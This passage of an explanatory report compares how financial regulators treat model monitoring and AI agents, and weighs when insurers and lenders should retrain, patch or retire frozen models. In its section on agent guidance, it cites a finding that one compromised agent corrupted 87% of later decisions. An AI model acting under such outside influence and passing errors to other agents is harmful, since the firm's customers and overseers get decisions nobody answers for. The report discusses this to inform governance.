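In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, and it adds no new legal duties. EIOPA expects insurers to consider fairness, data quality, records, human oversight and accuracy throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. Because the opinion covers claims handling, it is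 more relevant to a food-spoilage agent than the Act's high-risk rules are.

Controls need to differ between uses as well as between firms. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argues in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that governance should distinguish between uses of AI, because insurers use it throughout their business and each use brings different risks. An insurer that uses the same monthly dashboard for a pricing model and a claims agent would probably miss important failures in one of them.

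### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding law, and it classifies systems by what firms use them for. Its high-risk category includes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. The credit category covers only assessments of individuals, not companies, and excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Motor pricing and property claims are not classed as high-risk either, so the high-risk rules would not have applied to Direct Line's mispriced motor policies.

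The Act classifies systems by use and has no general exemption for agents, so a language-model agent that assesses a consumer's creditworthiness can be high-risk, just as a scorecard can. SR 26-2 separates the two by technology, and it contains detailed guidance for US banks on scorecards but none on agents.

The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release. IBM describes this as monitoring for performance drift or unintended harm in its comparison with SR 26-2. A firm that uses another company's system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties. A financial firm can meet the user's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

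The Act generally requires users to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Lenders usually wait 12 months to learn a loan's outcome, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the record of a bad decision before it knew the decision was bad. Financial firms must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

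As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit and insurance systems. A firm should therefore take its deadline from the amended law rather than rely on the original date.

BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* contrasts the EU's prescriptive duties with sector-by-sector guidance in the United States and a more flexible approach in Britain. The contrast is fair for credit scoring, but for property claims the positions of the EU and Britain are nearly reversed, because the Consumer Duty binds British insurers while the EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to European ones.

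### Canada's single guideline

OSFI's Guideline E-23 applies to both banks and insurers. It covers AI methods and does not exclude generative or agentic systems. It calls for firms to monitor each model in proportion to its risk, and for a review when a model's supporting components change. The guideline is not yet in effect, so there is no record of how well it works for agents.

The difference comes partly from how the two countries define a model. Under SR 26-2, a model turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a 3% probability of default, while OSFI's definition refers more broadly to results. Refusing a claim is easier to describe as a result than as a quantitative estimate, so an agent can fit the Canadian definition without a special rule.

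| Text | What to monitor | How often | Who acts | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Performance as clients, products and markets change | Depends on the model and its importance | The bank | No, but unsafe practices can lead to action |
| OCC framework, US national banks | Average performance and rare serious failures | Depends on possible harm and rate of change | Examiners ask, and the bank chooses its controls | No |
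| SS1/23, UK banks | Performance against defined triggers | Ongoing | The bank and its board | No, but the PRA expects banks to follow it |
| Consumer Duty, UK retail firms | Results for customers | Regularly, with a board report at least yearly | The firm and its board | Yes |
| NAIC bulletin, US insurers | Model drift, among other risks | No fixed interval | The insurer, with questions from the state | It is guidance, but the state laws behind it bind |
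| EIOPA opinion, EU insurers | Accuracy, fairness and data quality | Throughout the system's life | The insurer and its national supervisor | It interprets law that binds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance and harm | Throughout the system's life | The provider and the firm using the system | Yes, once the duties start |
| E-23, Canadian banks and insurers | Performance of models, including AI | In proportion to risk | The firm | It is a guideline, from May 2027 |

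### Do agents need their own guidance?

US regulators say they excluded AI agents from SR 26-2 because agents are new and changing quickly. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises banks, expects the more flexible approach to reduce banks' compliance work and let them focus on their most important models.

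*FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the response to the Mills Review from the British industry body TheCityUK, asks for clarification of how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. Some of TheCityUK's members would like non-binding examples. Others want further clarification only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem.

A technical argument also supports the exclusion. Most checks for scoring models need changes before they work on agents, so guidance that encouraged banks to apply them unchanged could give false reassurance and be worse than no guidance.

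The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the opposing case. It accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and that applying it rigidly slowed careful deployment, but objects that regulators removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents, and the bank must work out a good answer on its own.

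The article argues that agents need more explicit governance because they often work together. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread through a process in which nobody is responsible for the final result. The article cites a finding that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Because that agent was under somebody else's influence, the figure doesn't show how far errors from an outdated rule would spread. The article's more practical test is whether a bank can immediately name the person responsible for each agent's continuing performance.

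Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes a position between the two, arguing that regulators have signalled that definitive guidance is impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but that banks still have to deal with the risks. In Britain, LawFuel reports that firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI rules but found it hard to apply the existing ones to new situations. A parliamentary committee asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, and the October examples followed.

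The two sides partly disagree about whether formally optional guidance is optional in practice. The American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act even though regulators had issued it as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep demanding answers. Sullivan & Cromwell gives more weight to the new promise that banks won't be criticized merely for departing from the text. Both could be right, since an examiner can object to an unsupervised agent without relying on SR 26-2.

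The OCC's November framework came after both American pieces and addresses some of the complaint. It lists relevant subjects for banks, including rare failures and material changes, without prescribing methods that might soon be obsolete. But it covers only the banks that the OCC supervises, and it doesn't specify how much testing is enough, such as whether a bank with an agent that issues refunds should audit 30 files a month or 3,000.

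How much this matters depends on what firms do without detailed instructions. The American Banker article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures cover companies in general, and companies that plan to deploy agents within two years don't need mature governance yet. The failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms are more relevant, because those firms already had binding duties. They suggest that general rules alone don't produce good practice everywhere, though they don't show that more detailed guidance would have prevented the failings.

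There is therefore a stronger case for some specific guidance on agents than for extending the old model rules to them. Supervisors could, for example, set a short expectation that firms test every agent against each changed rule before the change takes effect. This would apply whichever language model a firm uses, and would still make sense after the technology changed.

### Under which regimes would a stale claims rule come to light?

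The insurer described earlier lowers its food-spoilage limit from AUD 500 to AUD 300, but its agent keeps using the old figure. If the same thing happened at a similar insurer in each of these jurisdictions, half of the regimes would not apply, and none would guarantee that anyone found the mistake.

| Regime | Covers this claims agent? | Would the stale rule come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No, it is for banks and excludes agents | No |
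| OCC framework | No, it is for banks | No |
| SS1/23 | No, it is for banks | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | No, property claims are not on the list | No |
| FCA's Consumer Duty | Yes | Probably, if customers lose money and the insurer checks payments |
| NAIC bulletin and state claims laws | Yes, where a state has issued the bulletin | Possibly, through a review of claim files |
| EIOPA opinion | Yes | Possibly, if the insurer tests accuracy against current rules |
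| OSFI's E-23 | Yes, from May 2027 | Possibly, if monitoring includes the claims manual |

The Consumer Duty is the most promising because it binds firms and concerns results, but it is better suited to catching underpayments than overpayments. After the cut to AUD 300, the agent overpays and the insurer bears the loss, so a review that looks only for harm to customers could pass all of those payments.

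Reviews that follow a change to the system have a different weakness, because they may not happen when a policy changes but the system does not. Canada's guideline may prompt a review when staff load a new claims manual, but if they forget to load it, the agent hasn't changed and there may be nothing to trigger one. A US national bank could have the same problem if it applied the OCC's point about material changes to an agent that handles refunds. To avoid this, a firm has to treat a change in the policy the agent is required to follow as a change to the agent, even when nobody has edited the agent.

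A supervisor who examines claim files could find the mistake directly, but a small random sample may miss the claims that involve a rarely used rule, as it can in the insurer's own audits. The supervisor would do better to ask for a list of the rules that changed during the year, with the first few decisions the agent made under each.

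## When should a firm retrain, patch or withdraw a frozen system?

Once a firm finds that a frozen system is making mistakes, it has to decide whether changing the system would do more good than harm. Without a change the mistakes will continue, but the firm has to pay to validate any update, and the update may introduce errors that the old version didn't make.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

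| What changed | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants or claims | PSI rises, but forecasts stay right in every group | Keep the model, and review lending limits, capital or staffing |
| Everyone's risk together | Ranking holds, but defaults exceed forecasts in every band | Recalibrate |
| The link between features and outcomes | Forecasts go wrong for some groups and not others | Retrain on newer outcomes |
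| A rule | Audits find errors in the cases that the rule affects | Correct the documents, search index, memory and test answers |
| The provider's language model | Fixed test prompts get different answers | Return to the old version, or test the new one |
| Nobody knows | Errors rise with no identifiable change | Refer decisions to people, or suspend the system |

Recalibration is the quickest way to correct a scoring model, but it works only if everyone's risk has changed together. If only borrowers with little credit history have become riskier, the lender needs to re-estimate that group's risk.

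Retraining is risky when the cause is unknown, because the new data may contain the fault. If a broken data feed has been recording some incomes as zero, a retrained model will learn from those zeros. The firm should send the affected decisions to people until it finds the cause. At ten minutes per claim, reviewing 10,000 claims a month would take about 11 people working 150 hours each. In the earlier audit example, refusals and large payments made up 1,000 of the 10,000 claims. If the insurer withdrew only the agent's authority to make those decisions, one person could do nearly all of the work.

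### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four update policies on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained a model on loans made before 2010, then scored each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

1. **Static.** The lender never changes the model.
2. **Yearly recalibration.** The lender keeps the model but uses the previous year's outcomes to convert its scores into new probabilities.
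3. **Yearly retraining.** The lender trains a new model each year on the previous three years of loans.
4. **Drift-triggered.** Each year the lender measures how far the features have moved from recent years. If they have moved little, it does nothing. After a moderate shift, it recalibrates only if calibration is poor. After a severe shift it retrains, and it also recalibrates if ranking or calibration has become poor.

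Rahman and Tabassum defined *volatility* as the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, ignoring direction. They set a penalty of five units for each retraining and one for each recalibration.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Interventions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | None | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 recalibrations | 9 |
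| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 9 retrainings | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 12 |

The drift-triggered policy achieved 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining with one retraining instead of nine. Its reported cost is 12 units, but its listed interventions should add up to 7. The difference is probably its initial training, which the static policy's cost excludes.

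The evidence that the policy was also the most stable is weak. The confidence intervals for volatility overlap widely, and the measure penalises improvements as much as declines. A model that was equally bad every year would score zero, the best possible result. A version of the policy with one fewer recalibration had higher volatility (0.035) but lower calibration error (2.6 points), so choosing the less volatile version meant accepting worse probabilities.

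Rahman and Tabassum also chose the policy's limits using the same nine years they tested it on, and they assumed that every loan's outcome was known at the end of its year. A real lender would have to set the limits in advance and wait longer for outcomes.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports weaker results for alarms. It tested retraining policies on LendingClub loans, computer-network traffic and simulated data, allowing each policy the same maximum number of retrainings. On the loans, which had artificial drift added, accuracy after the drift averaged 70.4% with scheduled retraining, 69.2% when the ADWIN detector triggered retraining and 66.7% when a high error rate triggered it. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 48.9%.

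In the simulations, the error-rate trigger used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began. ADWIN rarely reacted to gradual drift, and scheduled retraining beat it by 16 points in that case. The triggers did slightly better than the schedule only when the data kept switching between two patterns, and that advantage was not statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, models retrained on a schedule predicted best. Rahman and Tabassum argue for retraining on a trigger mainly because it costs less, and Dasari's main comparison did not count the retrainings a trigger avoids as a benefit.

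A schedule can also fail if each update takes longer than the interval between updates. In Dasari's simulations, retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520, so every second retraining was blocked. A lender that plans to replace its model every year but needs 13 months to train and validate a new one would replace it only every two years.

### Regular updates and old outcomes

Amed and colleagues designed PDx, a system for models that predict loan default, which tests new models (challengers) against the one in use. In every period, they trained challengers with four algorithms, both on all past data and on a moving window of recent data. They then deployed whichever model had the best AUC on the newest loans with known outcomes. The table compares this approach with freezing the first winner.

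| Loans | Frozen model, first period | Frozen model, 12th period | Updated model, 12th period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, monthly | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small businesses, quarterly | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheelers, monthly | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

The benefit of updating generally grew over time, though not steadily, whereas retrained detectors in Ozechi's fraud experiment kept a roughly constant lead. On the two-wheeler loans, updating did not help in the fourth month, and by the twelfth it had prevented only half of the decline. The later loans may have been harder to rank.

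Updating a model frequently doesn't remove the delay before loan outcomes are known. Amed and colleagues left a gap between the loans they used to choose a model and the loans it would score. For the small-business loans, they chose the first model using loans from early 2001 and used it to score loans from early 2002.

With the 12-month wait for outcomes and three-month review described earlier, a new model's most recent training loans are 15 months old when it goes live. If the lender replaces the model every month, the newest loans behind the current model will never be much older than that. If it replaces the model once a year, they will be 27 months old by the end of the year. Monthly replacement therefore keeps the training data up to a year more recent, but the data still can't reflect a change that began last month.

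### What an update can break

Retraining can make a model treat a temporary crisis as normal. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) refitted five models every year on Freddie Mac mortgages. Defaults jumped in 2020 during the pandemic, and once that year entered the training data, all five models overestimated extreme losses for 2021. The models that let regional risk vary over time overestimated them most. Upstart had the opposite problem when stimulus payments temporarily reduced defaults in its training data.

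Leaving crisis months out of the training data isn't necessarily safer, because the model would have no crisis data to learn from before the next one. A lender can train one version with those months and one without, and have people review the applicants for whom the two versions' predictions differ most.

Retraining on approved loans can also reinforce the lender's past decisions. If the lender approves a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, it should keep some of those loans out of training and use them to test each new model.

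Frequent updates also strain validation. If a lender produces a new model every month and validation takes three months, the lender will always have about three models under review. It could instead validate the retraining procedure and automatically limit how far each new model may differ from the last, but reviewers would then examine fewer individual models.

An update that improves average performance can still break cases that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such a case a *negative flip* and defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Suppose an agent used to handle 950 of 1,000 test claims correctly and now handles 960. If it fixed 40 old errors but made 30 new ones, on claims staff had learned to trust it with, its negative flip rate is 30 / 950 = 3.2%.

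Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this effect across three OpenAI models from 2026. They asked each model 900 questions on specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer fell by a statistically significant 20 points or more. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse.

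Some of the failures were formatting errors. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting differences. None of the test questions involved insurance claims, but an insurer's payment software may be just as strict about format.

### Testing and releasing an agent

*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a change of language model as a full release, because one customer request may involve several model calls, such as a safety check, a search query and the final answer. The new model could behave differently in each, so the firm should test them all.

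After a rule change, the insurer needs test claims for changed, unchanged and new rules. The changed-rule claims should include the AUD 480 food-spoilage claim with its new payment of AUD 300. Claims under unchanged rules, such as a windscreen repair, show whether the update has caused negative flips. If the insurer has started to cover spoiled medicines, it needs claims for that too, including some with missing facts that the agent should refer to a person. A single average over all three groups could hide a complete failure on the changed rule. The tests should also confirm that the agent received the new documents, since a builder in Context2Agent Bench overlooked newly added files.

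The insurer should run each claim several times. If an update leaves the agent handling one type of claim correctly only 80% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure for moving to a new model. The firm runs a set of migration tests, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail and repeats this until all the tests pass. It then runs regression tests on its current workload and adds any new failures to the migration tests. Tursio, the company that developed the procedure, took a couple of months to complete its first migration and a couple of weeks to complete one with the procedure.

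Tests can't include every claim, so the insurer should release the agent in stages. It can first let the new version propose payments without making them, then give it a random 5% of live claims, and increase that share if audits find no new problem. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and a new fault overpays 2% of them by AUD 130, a full release would lose AUD 26,000 a month, while the 5% trial would lose AUD 1,300. But a small trial can miss faults in rarely used rules, so the insurer should also test those rules directly.

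To be able to return to the old version, the firm has to save that version's prompts, settings, documents, search index and memory, as well as the name of its language model. Restoring all of them together could bring back an old claims limit, which the insurer can avoid by leaving the separate table of current limits, described earlier, out of the rollback. The insurer should also delete any notes the faulty version left in memory and correct the payments that version made.

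### When a provider retires the model

A firm that rents its language model can keep using a version only as long as the provider offers it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the underwriting agent described earlier, and it did so on 30 November. Some cloud platforms that offer Claude set their own retirement dates.

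In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for a specialised variant, but it may give only two weeks for a preview model. It may shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons, and some customers may be able to buy continued access. A customer's fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model.

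Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied code changes in open-source projects that were replacing retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. The late share was 89% for Anthropic's models, whose users had 60 to 114 days' notice, but only about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, but 97% of the replacements for one OpenAI preview model were late despite six months' notice. Banks and insurers may plan better than these projects, many of which may not have been in active use.

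The replacements needed a median of six added lines of code for simple applications, 63 for agents and nearly 700 for fine-tuned models. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

About 8% of the genuine replacements that Kim's reviewers checked involved a silent failure. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever after its model disappeared. When a request fails, an insurer's system should send the claim to a person and never refuse it by default.

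Retirement also prevents the insurer from rolling back to the original model or rerunning a disputed decision on it. The insurer should start testing a successor before the provider announces a retirement date, because a first migration as long as Tursio's would take up an entire 60-day notice period.

### The cost of fixing a fault

Suppose an insurer's agent overpays some claims by AUD 130 each, and the insurer plans to replace the agent in a year. Correcting it now would cost AUD 20,000 in testing and approval. The correction also has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that costs AUD 30,000 a month for two months before anyone finds it. The insurer should prefer the update to leaving the fault in place if

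H × M > V + q × F,

where H is the number of months left, M is the monthly loss from the existing fault, V is the cost of validation, q is the chance of a new fault and F is what that fault would cost. Here the right-hand side is 20,000 + 0.10 × 60,000 = AUD 26,000.

If the insurer can identify the affected claims automatically, a third option is to send them to staff at a cost of AUD 20 each.

| Affected claims a month | Leave the fault for a year | Refer the claims to staff for a year | Update the agent |
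|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | AUD 15,600 | AUD 2,400 | AUD 26,000 |
| 50 | AUD 78,000 | AUD 12,000 | AUD 26,000 |
| 200 | AUD 312,000 | AUD 48,000 | AUD 26,000 |

Updating the agent becomes cheaper than leaving the fault in place at 17 affected claims a month. If the insurer can also refer claims to staff, updating becomes the cheapest option only at 109 a month. With 200 affected claims, the insurer should refer them to staff while it tests the update.

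The chance of a new fault matters most when the options cost about the same. If 150 claims are affected, referring them costs AUD 36,000 a year, so the update stops being worthwhile once the chance of a new fault exceeds 27%.

This comparison doesn't work for a fault that underpays customers, because each error saves the insurer money. The insurer owes those customers the difference whatever the update costs. It should stop the wrong payments immediately, by referring the claims or suspending the agent, and then choose a permanent remedy.

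A lender faces a similar decision every time new outcomes arrive. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of each retraining to the cost of prediction errors over T periods. They prove that the cheapest schedule never includes more than

T − √(α / L)

retrainings. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by what a period's predictions would cost if all of them were wrong. L is the most that the error rate can differ between models trained one period apart.

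Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month and each error costs $50, so a month of nothing but errors would cost $500,000. Each extra month of data improves the error rate by at most 0.2 points. If retraining costs $200,000, α is 0.4 and √(0.4 / 0.002) = 14.1, which is more than the 12 months in the year, so the lender shouldn't retrain. If retraining costs $50,000, the lender should retrain at most four times, and even one retraining may be too many. Retraining once, in month six, could reduce the error rate by at most 1.2 points for seven months, which would save $42,000, less than the $50,000 cost.

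### The best cases for staying frozen and for continual updating

Freezing makes most sense when the link between features and outcomes is stable, outcomes arrive slowly and validation is expensive. Dasari considered using the IEEE-CIS card payments data and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the model's performance hadn't consistently worsened. In 51 of 54 trial settings, the drift detector ADWIN still used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the drift was supposed to begin. A firm that had frozen its model would have saved that money and kept a version that it understood and could use to reconstruct old decisions.

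Continual updating did best in Dasari's other experiments. A model that made a small adjustment after every case, with no full retraining, was 77.4% accurate on the simulated data after drift, compared with 65.8% for a model that stayed frozen between scheduled retrainings. Adding full retraining to a continually updated model made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons.

Those experiments used a simple linear model and revealed each correct answer immediately after the prediction. A lender that updated its model after every loan would still be learning from outcomes a year old. Frequent updates suit payment fraud better because some fraud reports arrive within days, but the firm would still have to wait for most of them, limit how much the model could change in a day and keep a frozen copy to fall back on.

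A firm that uses an agent can combine the two approaches. An insurer can keep the same language model and prompts for as long as the provider allows, and update only the table of limits when a rule changes. It then has to test a new limit only on the claims it affects and a sample of the rest, which costs much less than validating a new model.
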